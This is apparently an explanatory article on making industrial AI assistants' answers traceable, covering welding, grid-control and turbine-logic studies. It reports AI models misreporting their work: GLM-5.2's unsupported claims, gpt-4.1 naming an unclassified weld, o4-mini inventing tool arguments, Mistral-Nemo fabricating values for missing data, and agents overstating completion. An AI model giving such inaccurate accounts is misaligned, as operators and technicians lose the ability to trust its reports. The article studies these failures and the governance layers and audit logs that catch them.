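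A plant that needs both the higher scores and the trail could have ordinary software look up relevant entries for every question, instead of letting the model decide whether to search. Joo and Kim did not test this with their tower, but they note that some other systems make retrieval a fixed step. Their results suggest this might help, because the models called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials when the lessons of past incidents were in a searchable journal.

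The text may help less on new problems. In the three tasks whose answers it stated, the models avoided the most tempting wrong diagnosis 45 to 70 percentage points more often with the text than without it. In the two incidents whose lessons it did not contain, the changes were +13 and −3 points. All of these results come from a single plant.

The live runs reached the target band equally often with either form of knowledge. Traceable knowledge did not make the reports reliable, since GLM-5.2 had the query tools in the runs where 47% to 59% of its claims were unsupported. An entry about the humidity setpoint can explain what the setpoint does, but it cannot show the current value or whether the model has just changed it. To check whether the model made a change, Joo and Kim recommend relying on the safety layer's log instead of the model's account. Their log is an ordinary one, without the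 signature that tool receipts add to the record of each call.

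## A welding assistant that answered from incomplete data

A log of commands exposed GLM-5.2's false reports because it contained no commands. Such a log helps less when an assistant did call its tools, every call succeeded, and the answer still lacks the evidence it needs. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan and General Motors, looked for failures of this kind. (Ajenifujah also co-wrote the AgentAM study.) It measured *orchestration errors*, which are wrong answers caused by how the model chose, ordered or combined tool calls, although every tool worked correctly.

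### Questions about eight welds

Ultrasonic welding joins metal parts without melting them. A tool called the horn vibrates about 20,000 times a second and rubs the clamped parts together until they bond. Manufacturers use it to connect the tabs of lithium-ion batteries, among other things. The horn wears, and dirt on the metal weakens the joint, but both are hard to see on the factory floor, so software infers them from sensor data.

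The researchers already had software that takes about a second of signals from four sensors for each weld, or *cycle*, and classifies the welding tool as new, worn or damaged and the metal surface as clean, polished or contaminated. They left this software unchanged and wrapped it as ten tools for the assistant. One loads a cycle, six, including the classifier, read the loaded cycle, and three search files. The reading tools do not take a cycle number and always act on the cycle loaded last, so loading a second cycle replaces the first.

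Five of the six main questions concerned the same eight cycles, numbered from 12798 to 12970. They included which cycle was most worn, how many had a classifier confidence below 0.99, and which was the first that was not "new". The sixth compared two cycles. A script computed each correct answer directly from the monitoring software, and a model's answer counted only if it matched exactly.

This grading separates the model's mistakes from the classifier's. On conditions left out of its training, the classifier identified the tool correctly 92.2% of the time but the surface only 56.8%. A model could therefore get full marks on a surface question by accurately reporting a wrong classification.

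| Model | Six questions, three runs each | Three of the questions, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 18 | 80 of 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 80 of 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 of 18 | 72 of 81 |
| o4-mini | 17 of 18 | 69 of 81 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 12 of 18 | 58 of 81 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7 of 18 | 44 of 81 |

Scores on the six questions ranged from 39% to 100%. All six models answered perfectly when a question concerned a single cycle, so the errors came when they had to collect and combine several values.

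### Nine successful calls and a wrong answer

For the question about the first cycle that was not new, the right answer was 12891, the fourth on the list. In all three runs that the researchers audited, gpt-4.1 answered 12798, the first on the list. It got there in three steps:

1. It loaded all eight cycles in a row. Each load succeeded and replaced the one before, so only the last cycle, 12970, was still loaded.
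2. It called the classifier once and received the class of 12970.
3. It answered 12798.

The model had used nine of its 60 permitted tool calls, so it could have made more. All nine calls were real and the classifier worked properly, but the model had no classification of 12798 when it gave that answer. An operator who saw only a list of calls could think the answer was sound, because the assistant had loaded 12798, run the classifier and named 12798. In production, a technician who trusted the answer would examine the wrong weld and might miss the first one made with a worn or damaged tool.

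Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same question correctly by loading and classifying one cycle at a time until it reached cycle 12891. It read only four of the eight cycles, but that was enough because the later ones could not change which came first.

### What went wrong in the 15 failures

Ajenifujah and colleagues reran four of the questions for a total of 72 attempts, logging every returned value, and replayed the 15 attempts that failed. In ten, the model never obtained the value that decided the answer. In four, it obtained that value but combined the results wrongly. In the last, it invented arguments for a tool. Every valid tool result matched the value behind the right answer, so the tools were not at fault.

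Nine of the 15 failures followed the pattern in the trace above. One of the two GPT-4.1 models loaded all eight cycles before reading anything, then named the first one on the list.

o4-mini invented arguments for the tool that summarises a cycle's sensor signals. The tool takes no arguments, but in seven of its eight calls the model passed made-up sensor values, and the software rejected each of these calls with an explicit error. The model therefore had a real summary for only one of the eight cycles, but it still named one as having the largest signal. Sethi and colleagues found that agents almost never gave misleading answers after a signalled failure, but this case shows that an explicit error is not a complete safeguard. o4-mini also made 87 calls with made-up values when the researchers reworded the question. The problem was barely visible in its score of 17 out of 18.

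Some correct answers may also have come from incomplete data, which the audit would have missed because it replayed only failures. All 18 attempts to count the low-confidence cycles correctly answered zero, but a model that had read just one cycle would also have answered zero. The cycle with the highest surface confidence was 12798, the first one, so a model that named the first cycle would have been right. Exact-match grading can't distinguish these answers from properly grounded ones, so a plant that tests an assistant this way should probably check the traces of its successes too.

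Stopping too early is a known problem in other industrial tests. *SPIN* (2026), a study of how models plan industrial tasks, has a separate failure category for runs that end before the model has enough evidence for its answer. An automated analysis of 881 runs in *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about industrial equipment, found 122 cases where the agent overstated what it had completed.

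### One call at a time

By default, gpt-4.1 can request several tool calls in one response, but OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a setting that limits each response to at most one. In October 2026, Ajenifujah and colleagues reran the six questions ten times each with this setting, and gpt-4.1 answered 60 of 60 correctly, up from 25 of 60 with the default setting.

The improvement is large, given that neither the model nor the tools changed. A plausible explanation is that a model sending one load at a time can read each cycle before loading the next, which it can't do when it sends eight loads together. Sending single loads costs more, because it takes more responses and the software resends the whole growing history with each one.

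The setting does not prevent the mistake, since a model can still load eight cycles in eight separate responses. Changing the tools would be safer. If the classifier took a cycle number and returned it with the class, the model would not have to keep track of which cycle was loaded. In its guide, OpenAI similarly advises merging functions that are always called in sequence and designing tools so that invalid states cannot be expressed. Ajenifujah and colleagues are now testing tools that name the cycle in every call.

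A better model may not make up for a bad interface. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) argues that if two situations require different actions but look identical through the interface, extra reasoning cannot guarantee the right choice. The welding tools did not completely hide the difference, because gpt-4.1 could have worked out which cycle was loaded from the order of its own calls.

The study covers one welding process, one set of tools and two vendors, and its scores are a poor guide to which model is best. gpt-4.1 came last in the welding study, although it led the published AssetOpsBench leaderboard with about 65%, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026).

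Newer models have also overtaken the ones that failed most. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI will shut down both GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027. The Claude models made no mistakes on the original questions, and all 11 of their errors on the reworded ones concerned the most worn cycle, where five cycles were practically tied. But the researchers did not test any open-weight models, which plants can run on their own hardware, so it is unclear how common these failures would be in those models.

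### A correct reading copied wrongly

An assistant can also read all the data it needs and then lose a value before answering. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested how well models work as they must handle more data. In one simulated factory task, the model had to list every sensor reading from a given hour that was outside its normal range.

The model's database query correctly returned a vibration of 1.61 for machine M006, within the normal range of 0.5 to 2.0. The model then wrote a program to compare the readings with their limits, but it retyped the readings into the code and entered 2.46 for M006. The program ran correctly on the wrong number, so the final report listed a healthy machine as abnormal. The opposite error would have hidden a machine that was vibrating too much.

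Zeng and colleagues present this as an example and do not report how often it happens, though they found such distortions more common when models handled a lot of text. The models' overall scores fell sharply as the amount of text grew. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks with about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of data, but only 14.7% with 256,000.

Newer systems do much better. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% at 256,000 tokens with a newer model, Qwen3.8-Max. The software keeps tool results as variables in a running program, so the model can refer to a result by name without copying it out. The better model surely accounts for some of the gain. *Folio* (Ruan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it kept the model the same. Its software solved 66 of 75 tasks, against 54 when the model had to summarise its own history.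 It gives each tool call an identifier and lets the model run code on the full stored result. In the paper's example, the model counts a table's rows with code to confirm that all 900 are there, then saves the finding with the identifier of the call that returned the table.

The M006 report lacked that link back to the source call. A monitor that checked only whether each number in the report appeared somewhere in the trace would have accepted 2.46, because the number was in the program. To catch the error, software would have to trace the value from the report through the program to the database query, where it would find 1.61.

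### What the record has to show

The welding trace shows how much an operator could learn from records of increasing detail:

| What the record includes | For gpt-4.1's answer, 12798 | What an operator could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the calls | Eight loads and one classification, no errors | Nothing looks wrong |
| Returned values | One class and its confidence | The assistant classified only one cycle |
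| The cycle each value belongs to | 12970 | The assistant never classified the cycle it named |
| The cycles the question required | 12798, 12810, 12855 and 12891 | The assistant had read none of them |

The third row should be easy to provide, but the study lists only a prediction and a confidence as the classifier's output, so someone would have to work out the cycle from the order of the loads. A tool that returns the cycle number with the result saves the operator that work. Similarly, AgentAM's model stopped inventing a training range once its tool returned the real one.

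The fourth row is the hardest, because the required items may not appear in any tool call. The welding questions listed their cycles, but plant questions often do not list the items they cover. To answer whether all the relief valves on a line are within their test dates, the assistant has to get the list of valves from the plant's equipment register, and it may fetch only part of that list. In another LOCA-bench task, a model fetched the first 100 products from a shop that had more than 200, found no match and concluded that there was none. If the tool had returned the total with each page, the surrounding software could have shown next to the answer that the model had read less than half of the list. Measurements over time can have similar gaps, so the grid control-room assistant covered next checks its time series for completeness.

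The required items also depend on the question. Reading four cycles was enough to find the first that was not new, but finding the most worn requires reading all eight. For questions that staff ask often, engineers could write a rule that works out the required items and compares them with the items read, but then they might as well let a script answer the question. Ajenifujah and colleagues note that a short script could have answered every question in their study, and that the language model's advantage is that it accepts questions nobody has written a rule for. For routine safety checks such as the valve dates, it is probably best to have the model recognise the question and the script do the counting.

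No such list exists for an open question such as why a line tripped. The record can show which alarms, readings and work orders the assistant read, but the operator has to judge whether the assistant missed something important.

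## A grid control-room assistant that takes every number from backend results

Completeness is easier to check for measurements over time than for a list of relief valves, because the sampling interval determines how many readings a period should contain. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built this check into an assistant for grid control rooms. Their design also does not let the language model write numbers. The model puts an identifier where a number should go, and ordinary software replaces it with a value from a tool's result.

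Grid operators want help from AI but are cautious about it. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) lists outage planning and forecasting among the possible uses at PJM, a large US grid operator, but adds that nobody is talking about autonomous operation of the grid. If people keep making the decisions, they need reliable numbers.

### The provenance requirement

Mylonas and colleagues require every quantity the operator sees to come from a deterministic backend computation, such as a summary of measurements or a simulation of the grid. The model must not generate a number or change a computed one. The system must also log every tool call with its arguments, times, status and summarised output. A deterministic computation always gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so its outputs are still wrong when its inputs are.

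The backend is a *digital twin*, a software model that takes in measurements from the real system it represents. This one represents the Greek transmission network as 35 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), 46 lines and 20 loads. Its historical measurements come from a European data platform, the Greek grid operator and a weather service.

The model can request nine tools, including ones that retrieve a series of measurements, look up the network's layout, simulate the grid at a given hour and simulate the loss of a line. Three of the nine need the operator's approval, partly because EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, including safety components in electricity supply.

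A *governance layer* of ordinary software sits between the model and these tools. The model can produce only a tool request or a final response, both in a fixed format. The layer checks this output as data and never runs it as code.

### One request from question to record

Suppose an operator asks for the 3 March peak in total load, which is the country's electricity demand. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the assistant's design.

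1. The model proposes a call to the retrieval tool, with total load as the variable and the start and end of the day as the window.
2. The layer checks that the tool is on its list of permitted tools, that the arguments have the right form, that the call does not repeat an earlier one and that it needs no approval. An impossible date would stop the request here, before any tool ran.
3. The tool fetches 24 hourly readings.
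4. Ordinary code summarises them as a maximum, a minimum and a completeness figure. The model never sees the 24 readings.
5. The layer turns each summary value into a *typed fact*, a value stored with its variable, unit, time and producing tool. F1 is the maximum, 7,412 MW at 19:00, and F2 is the minimum, 4,385 MW at 04:00. The checked arguments also get identifiers, so P1 is the start of the window and P2 the end.
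6. The model writes: "Between P1 and P2, total load peaked at F1 and was lowest at F2. An evening peak is typical for a working day."
7. The layer replaces each identifier with its value and adds a Results block and a source line.

The operator then reads something like this:

> Between 3 March 2026 00:00 and 4 March 2026 00:00, total load peaked at 7,412 MW (19:00) and was lowest at 4,385 MW (04:00). An evening peak is typical for a working day.
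>
> Results
>
> F1: total load, maximum, 7,412 MW, 3 March 2026 19:00, time-series retrieval
>
> F2: total load, minimum, 4,385 MW, 3 March 2026 04:00, time-series retrieval
>
> Source: time-series retrieval; variable: total load; start: 3 March 2026 00:00; end: 4 March 2026 00:00

The parameters need identifiers because the model is not allowed to write any numbers, including those in dates. After each tool result, the model can either answer or request another tool, up to a default limit of five steps.

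The layer also keeps an audit record, which for this request would contain roughly the following:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and checked arguments | Time-series retrieval; total load; 3 March 2026 00:00 to 4 March 2026 00:00 |
| Status and duration | Succeeded; 0.16 seconds |
| Raw result | All 24 hourly readings |
| Summary | 24 of 24 expected readings; maximum and minimum with their times |
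| Final response | The text the operator received |

An investigator could use this record to recompute the maximum from the raw readings. Many companies apparently have no comparable record. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why.

### Literal numbers, unknown identifiers and missing data

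If the model writes "7,412 MW" instead of F1, the layer withholds the whole text, and the operator receives a fixed-format version of the latest summary instead. This happens even if the number is right, which seems wasteful, but it means the layer never has to check whether a number is correct. Checking whether the number appears somewhere in the trace would be less strict and more likely to let a false number through, as with the false vibration reading in LOCA-bench.

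The layer also withholds the text and delivers the summary if the model cites an unknown identifier, such as F9 when there are only two facts.

The system does not catch an identifier that exists but is the wrong one. If the model swapped F1 and F2, the answer would give peak load as 4,385 MW, and the operator would have to notice that this value is labelled as the minimum in the Results block. Such errors may be rare. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, tested an early version of the idea, in which a model wrote references to data fields and a parser filled in the values. In summaries of basketball games, more than 99.5% of the references pointed to the right field. When software instead searched the finished text for matching values, it picked the right field only 35% to 46% of the time. Having the model cite its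 source as it writes is therefore much better than looking for a match afterwards.

If the summary contains a flag for invalid, implausible or incomplete data, the layer still delivers the value but adds a line about data quality.

The layer replaces the answer with a diagnostic about incomplete data when a window has fewer than half the distinct readings that the sampling interval implies. With hourly data, a day with only 12 of its 24 readings would still get an answer. The 12 missing hours could easily include the evening peak, so the maximum in that answer could be much too low. A plant might sensibly set a stricter threshold for maxima than for averages, since a few missing hours usually distort an average less.

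The simulations have similar protections. A missing measurement stays missing instead of becoming zero. If the simulation fails to find a solution, the layer reports the assessment as unavailable, because reporting "zero violations" would lead the operator to believe that the grid was within its limits when the check had not been completed.

Other designs are more lenient with numbers that lack a source. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant for studying new grid connections that leaves such numbers in the answer and adds a warning. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the model writes the number itself and tags it with a data source. The display software then checks the number against the source and marks it as verified if they match. An untagged number appears without a mark, so the reader has to notice that the mark is missing.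 For a control room, withholding seems better, especially since the operator still gets the summary.

### Results with the layer in place

Most of the benchmark's 118 tasks were ordinary questions about measurements, notifications, network layout and simulations. Others involved actions that need approval, malformed requests, missing data or failed services. The benchmark also included adversarial inputs, and the layer's rules held on those too.

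Mylonas and colleagues ran every task five times, for 590 runs in total, with Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small model they hosted themselves. Of these runs, 331 ended in an answer, and a backend result or a checked argument supported every number in those answers. The layer withheld the model's text in only four of the 331, so the model nearly always cited identifiers as instructed.

The assistant completed the task in 93.7% of the 590 runs, counting five unclear answers as failures. Of the other 32 failures, 11 came from choosing the wrong tool or arguments. In seven more, the model listed the tables it had queried instead of the table names the tool had returned. None of these answers contained an ungrounded number.

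Mylonas and colleagues then ran the benchmark three times with each of four self-hosted models. Task success varied from 89.8% to 94.1%, but the four rules held in all 1,416 runs: only permitted tools ran, no run exceeded its step limit, no action that needed approval ran without it, and every number had a backend source. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took almost two seconds.

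### What 331 out of 331 proves

A perfect score on 331 answers does not prove that the true rate is 100%. Suppose that each answer independently has a probability *p* of being fully grounded. The chance that *n* answers in a row are all grounded is then *p*ⁿ. The lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that would produce such a score 5% of the time:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

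The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Dividing by *n* = 331 gives −0.00905, and *e* to that power is 0.991, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is 99.1%.

If the true rate of grounded answers were 99%, a perfect score on 331 answers would have a probability of 3.6%. If it were 99.5%, the probability would be 19%, so the test can't rule out one ungrounded answer in every 200.

Even this bound is probably too high, because the runs were not independent. Mylonas and colleagues generated the tasks from templates and repeated each one five times with the model's randomness set to zero, so they say the bound applies to their benchmark, not to live operation. If the repetitions added no information, *n* would be about 66 and the bound would fall to 95.6%.

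The design is arguably better evidence than the statistics. If the layer correctly catches every literal number, no ungrounded number can reach the operator, whatever the model writes. The runs therefore mainly test the layer for bugs, and more varied tests, such as numbers spelled out as words, would find more bugs than further repetitions.

### The same model without the layer

For comparison, Mylonas and colleagues kept Mistral-Nemo and the tools but removed the governance layer. The model received raw tool outputs of up to 12,000 characters each and was prompted to answer directly instead of citing identifiers. Over three repetitions of the benchmark, 273 runs ended in an answer, and only 107 of those (39.2%) were grounded. With the layer, all 199 answers were grounded.

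The model did worst on the missing-data tasks. In all 30 runs, it answered with fabricated values for periods that had no data. An operator would have had no reason to suspect this, because the tools were connected and the question was ordinary.

Without the layer, the model chose the right tool and arguments on ordinary questions almost as often as with it (95.2% of the time, against 96.8%). But 94 of its 186 runs on those questions still contained unsupported quantities.

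The 39.2% is a share of answers, and one unsupported number was enough to fail an answer, so the share of individual numbers with support was probably higher. Mistral-Nemo is also a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better without the layer. In the AgentAM study, Claude Opus 4.5 reported every spatter value from its tools correctly without such a layer, though those tools returned a few clearly labelled values instead of thousands of characters.

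Mylonas and colleagues also tested a version that kept the layer but replaced the language model with fixed routing rules. All 199 answers were grounded, but the router completed only 77.4% of the runs on ordinary questions, compared with 92.5% for the language model. It failed every question that needed two tools because it could select only one. A router might be good enough for a control room with a short list of routine questions, and its answers would contain no text written by a model.

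### What summarising and output validation each add

Two stages of the layer deal directly with numbers. *Summarisation* reduces the tool's output before the model sees it, and *output validation* checks the model's text before the operator sees it. Mylonas and colleagues tested all four on/off combinations of these stages on 44 tasks with numerical answers, running each task three times per combination, for a total of 132 runs per combination.

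| Summarisation | Output validation | Model's text cited numbers only by identifier | Model's text had an unsupported number | Delivered answers grounded | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 130 | 1 | 132 | 90.2% |
| Off | On | 72 | 9 | 132 | 85.6% |
| On | Off | 130 | 1 | 131 | 90.9% |
| Off | Off | 72 | 9 | 123 | 80.3% |

Summarisation mainly helped the model follow the rules. Without it, 60 of the 132 texts broke the rule on identifiers, up from two. Only nine of those 60 contained an unsupported number, so most of the violations would not have misled anyone about a value.

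Output validation kept the unsupported numbers from the operator. Without summaries, it raised the number of grounded answers from 123 to 132. With summaries, it made a difference in only one run, and task success was slightly lower because the layer also withheld a correct answer. For this model and these tasks, output validation was mostly a precaution. It may still justify the few milliseconds it adds, because a plant can later change its model or prompt, and the new combination may follow the rules less well.

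With both stages switched off, there were nine ungrounded answers in 132 runs (6.8%). With the whole layer removed, 94 of 186 runs (about half) contained unsupported quantities. The two sets of tasks are not identical, but the gap is far too large for that alone to explain.

The larger drop cannot be attributed to summarisation or output validation alone, because removing the whole layer also removed the identifiers and the checks on tool calls, and changed the prompt. The identifiers may well matter a lot, since 72 of the 132 texts complied with the rule even when the model saw raw data. But no test removed only the identifiers, so their separate effect is unknown.

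### Words that the layer does not check

In the invented answer about 3 March, the sentence "An evening peak is typical for a working day" comes from the model's memory, not from a tool. The layer delivers it because it contains no number. It would also deliver "there is no cause for concern" or "the line can safely go out of service", which matter far more. AgentAM's answer guard similarly could not catch verdicts without numbers.

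In a mild example from the benchmark, the model replied in three of the missing-data runs that the data were unavailable, but it had not called the retrieval tool to check. The replies were true only because these tasks asked about periods without data. They were still unsupported claims, and a rule about numbers could not stop them.

Solatorio's protocol has the same limit, and Solatorio warns that users may take a mark on a number as a guarantee of the whole answer. A Results block could mislead operators in the same way, and a list of correct values under a wrong conclusion might even make that conclusion more convincing.

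Part of the solution is to have tools compute the verdicts. The grid simulation already does this for voltages by counting how many fall outside the network's stored limits. A pressure tool could likewise compare the reading on V-101 with the plant's limit for opening a vessel and return the result as a typed fact. The model could still add an unsupported remark, but the operator could check it against the computed verdict.

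### Grounded numbers that are physically wrong

To simulate a given hour, the software divides the measured total load equally among the 20 loads in the network model, so each gets 5% of national demand. Real demand is much less even, since a large share of the Greek population lives around Athens. The simulation may therefore show a line well below its limit when the real line is close to its limit. The assistant's answer would still be grounded, because it would accurately report the simulation's result.

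Mylonas and colleagues say that their rule covers where a number comes from, and that the system assesses physical validity separately. They cite earlier work for the accuracy of the digital twin. A grid operator that adopted the system could replace the equal split with measurements from each substation.

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, set a stricter rule. Every number must come from a trusted tool, and the final answer must also pass checks of physical and operational limits, such as maximum voltages or the balance of power. These checks would catch a schedule that overloads a charging site, but not necessarily the equal split, because a simulation with the wrong loads can satisfy every physical equation and every limit. Rojas and colleagues accept that a trusted tool can be wrong and note that engineers also check its input assumptions.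 For the Greek model, engineers could do this directly by comparing the simulated line flows with measured ones.

### The right number for a different question

The wrong tool or argument choices are harder to dismiss, because they produced answers that looked entirely normal. There were 11 in 310 runs on ordinary questions, about 3.5%. In five, the model retrieved a series similar to the right one, such as the generation forecast instead of the load forecast, or solar instead of wind. Three simulations used the wrong hour, and two retrievals started on the wrong day. In the last case, the model ignored the requested number of notifications.

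All 11 answers were grounded. Some of the errors would be hard to spot from the value alone, since a country's generation and load are often similar in size. To catch them, the operator has to compare the question with the answer's source line, which names the series and the dates. Mylonas and colleagues plan to add a fixed list of easily confused sources to the layer, which would ask the operator to clarify before it retrieves data. That would help with the five cases of confused series, but probably not with the wrong hours and dates.

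Stronger models make this kind of mistake too. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answer questions about company filings, then checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right thing. In 5.3% to 14.9% of the checked claims, the model had copied or calculated a number correctly, but the number belonged to the wrong company, period, unit or concept. These claims made up 67.5% to 81.8% of all failing claims, depending on the model. In one answer, GPT-6 Astra gave a group's shareholding as 256 shares, which was the holding of just one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Filings are very different from grid data, but in both studies the models rarely copied a number incorrectly and more often chose the wrong number to copy.

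### A script in place of the operator

No control-room staff took part in the Greek study. For tasks that needed approval, the benchmark script approved the assistant's proposals in place of an operator. The study could therefore test whether the layer waits for approval, but not whether a person would approve the right things. In three runs, the assistant proposed simulating the loss of only one line when the request had named two. A busy operator might have noticed the omission, or might have approved the proposal and assumed the result covered both lines.

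The same uncertainty applies to the source line. Mylonas and colleagues fairly call a wrong read "a checkable event rather than a silent one", but the error still goes unnoticed if nobody checks. They plan to compare how operators work with the dashboard alone and with the assistant, and to measure whether operators catch answers that come from the wrong source.

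## Power-plant assistants and the choice of authoritative source

The Greek assistant's source line shows which tool and series a number came from, but that helps only if the source is the right one for the plant. In 2019, a failed strainer released about 4,500 kg of flammable isobutylene, which exploded, killing one worker and injuring at least 30 others. According to AIChE's *Are Your P&IDs Up to Date?* (2024), the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) used for the plant's hazard analysis did not show the strainer, a check valve or a manual isolation valve. An assistant could have cited and quoted that drawing exactly and still omitted the strainer that failed.

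A source is *authoritative* for a question if it determines what the equipment does or what staff must do. For questions about a turbine's automatic shutdown, the authoritative source is the logic in that turbine's controller, not a manual for turbines of the same type. Fu and Gabriel, who work for the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova, first tried the wrong source before finding the authoritative one. Their assistant is now in use at two gas power plants. Both plants are *air-gapped*. Site rules keep data inside the plant, so the database, the application and the language model run on a single local server. The assistant can read alarms and historian data but cannot write to the control system.

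### How engineers trace a trip

Every few tens of milliseconds, a gas turbine's controller runs its *control logic*, a large network of small operations called function blocks. A block might compare two values, start a timer, or combine several true-or-false conditions. Signals carry each block's output to the inputs of other blocks. When a *protection signal* becomes true, the controller *trips* the turbine, or shuts it down automatically.

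An engineer can learn little from a protection signal's name about what triggered it. Finding the cause means tracing the signal backwards through the logic blocks, which can take hours and require a senior engineer's expertise. General knowledge about turbines is not enough, because no two plants have identical logic.

Take the signal L86CBPS_F_A, which becomes true when a compressor bleed valve is not where the controller told it to be. The trace leads back through two blocks that pass the value along to a third, RUNG_29, which applies this rule:

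(A or D) and (not B) and C

A is true when the valve's position deviates from the command. B and C are two other conditions on the turbine's state. D is the block's output fed back as an input, a latch that keeps the signal on after the deviation ends. If the valve sticks while B is false and C is true, the turbine trips.

### A printout that looked like the source

Fu and Gabriel first tried to rebuild this network from a 6,979-page PDF, the printout that engineers at the plant routinely exchange. They gave a vision-language model each page as an image and asked it to list the blocks, signals, connections and equations. The output from individual pages looked plausible, so they went on to process the whole document.

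Only about half of the connections Qwen 3.5-397B listed were real, even though the scoring ignored which input of a block each signal went to. The model got 36% of the equations exactly right in the full run, compared with 75% on a sample of 100 pages, so testing only the sample would have greatly overstated its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 4% right on the same sample. The full run took 3.1 hours and cost about $124, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the errors.

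The printout itself was the authoritative source. About 65% of its pages were not diagrams, but the model found blocks and signals on them anyway. Printed labels did not always match the controller's internal names, and connections that ran from one page to the next were lost. The model also sometimes dropped a "not" from an equation. In the rule for the bleed valve, dropping the "not" before B would reverse the condition on B. Later stages of the software did not recheck the connections, so these errors carried over into every answer. A wrong answer that cited its page would still have pointed to a real page of a plant document.

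### The native export

After this failure, Fu and Gabriel asked the controls engineers where the printout came from. They learned that the tool engineers use to write the logic can also export it as a table, called the Block Pin Report, with one row for each input or output of each block. The project team had not known about the report because engineers did not usually share it.

Ordinary code turns this table into a graph, with blocks and signals as nodes and connections as links. The graph contains the logic that the controller executes, unlike the maintenance knowledge graphs that connect equipment with work orders. At a site with seven controllers, 812,547 rows became a graph of 221,406 nodes and 402,240 links in under 30 seconds on a laptop. The code identifies each block by its controller, program and task as well as its name, because a name like RUNG_1 can occur in more than 150 places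 in one controller.

Fu and Gabriel recommend looking for the source before choosing a model, and extend this advice to P&IDs and electrical diagrams. The advice is good where an export exists, but *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) reports that most industrial P&IDs are still PDFs or physical drawings. A vision model may be the only affordable option for those. An assistant that relies on one should at least tell the operator that a model read the connection from a drawing.

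An export of the control logic is authoritative only until someone changes the logic. Fu and Gabriel rebuild the graph from a new export after each change, give it a version and never mix records from different revisions, so an engineer can tell which configuration an answer came from. But they do not describe an automatic check that the graph matches the logic now running in the controller. If an engineer changes a timer on Tuesday and nobody exports the new logic, an answer about that timer on Wednesday will correctly cite Monday's version but give the old setting. Comparing the date of the export with the date of the controller's last change would catch this.

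### Eight fixed operations

In a second prototype, a language model searched the graph and could call several tools, write its own database queries and decide when to stop. Fu and Gabriel replaced this with *bounded retrieval*, in which each question triggers at most one of eight fixed operations. Four of these look up a block, a signal, the blocks that produce a signal or the blocks that use it. The others trace what lies upstream or downstream, find a path between two points, or return part of the graph.

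A question goes through four steps:

1. Simple rules look for names and phrases such as "what drives". If they do not settle the matter, the language model picks one of the eight operations or declares the request unsupported, and the assistant then declines to answer.
2. Software looks up the names in the graph. If a name is missing, the assistant reports that; if a block name occurs in several places, it asks which one the user means.
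3. Fixed code runs the operation.
4. The model explains the result. It cannot change the retrieved graph, which the engineer sees as well.

The model therefore never plans a search, but it still writes the explanation freely. In the Greek system, by contrast, the backend fills in the numbers.

The software also limits each trace to ten hops and 150 nodes. Getting from one signal through a block to the next signal takes two hops, so a trace should reach back through about five blocks. The bleed-valve trace needed only three, but a graph would omit a cause six blocks back even if everything it showed was correct. The software records when a limit has cut a trace short, and the engineer needs to see that record.

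### What the benchmark supports

Fu and Gabriel compared the two designs on 40 questions, running each three times. Both designs used the same graph and the same model, Qwen 3.5-35B.

| Measure | Model plans the search | Eight fixed operations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| 95% of responses within | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Overlap of retrieved nodes between runs | 0.61 | 1.0 |
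| Mean correctness score | 85% | 94% |

The overlap is the number of nodes that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. The model that planned its own search made between 0 and 31 calls to the graph. The zero is the most worrying figure, because it means the model sometimes answered a question about the plant's logic without looking at that logic. With the fixed operations, the software always retrieved evidence first.

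The savings in tokens and time are reliable because Fu and Gabriel measured them directly. The design almost guarantees the perfect overlap, since fixed code returns the same nodes for the same request. This consistency is still useful, because two engineers who ask about the same trip will see the same graph. But the overlap score doesn't show that the graph answers their question, since a system that always retrieved the same wrong signal would also score 1.0.

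The correctness scores are weaker evidence. A language model graded the answers against reference answers that software had also generated, and no person independently reviewed them. The questions came from eight templates and concerned the surroundings of a single alarm, in one vendor's format. The phrase rules in the first step probably handle templated questions better than they would handle a tired operator's wording. The test contained only questions that the eight operations can answer, so the other design's flexibility could not raise its score. Fu and Gabriel treat the scores as a way to compare the designs, not as an estimate of accuracy in the field.

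### A correct graph with a doubtful explanation

Fu and Gabriel's example answer shows why the engineer should see the graph as well as the prose. It gives the path to RUNG_29 and the equation, then describes TNK14HS2_SEL and several similar upstream signals as "tank level and pressure indicators". That description is probably wrong, and seems to come from treating "TNK" as short for "tank". In *Bleed Valve*, a forum thread among turbine engineers, Ayman looked up TNK14HS1 and TNK14HS2 on another turbine and found 95% and 93%, which are settings for a speed relay.

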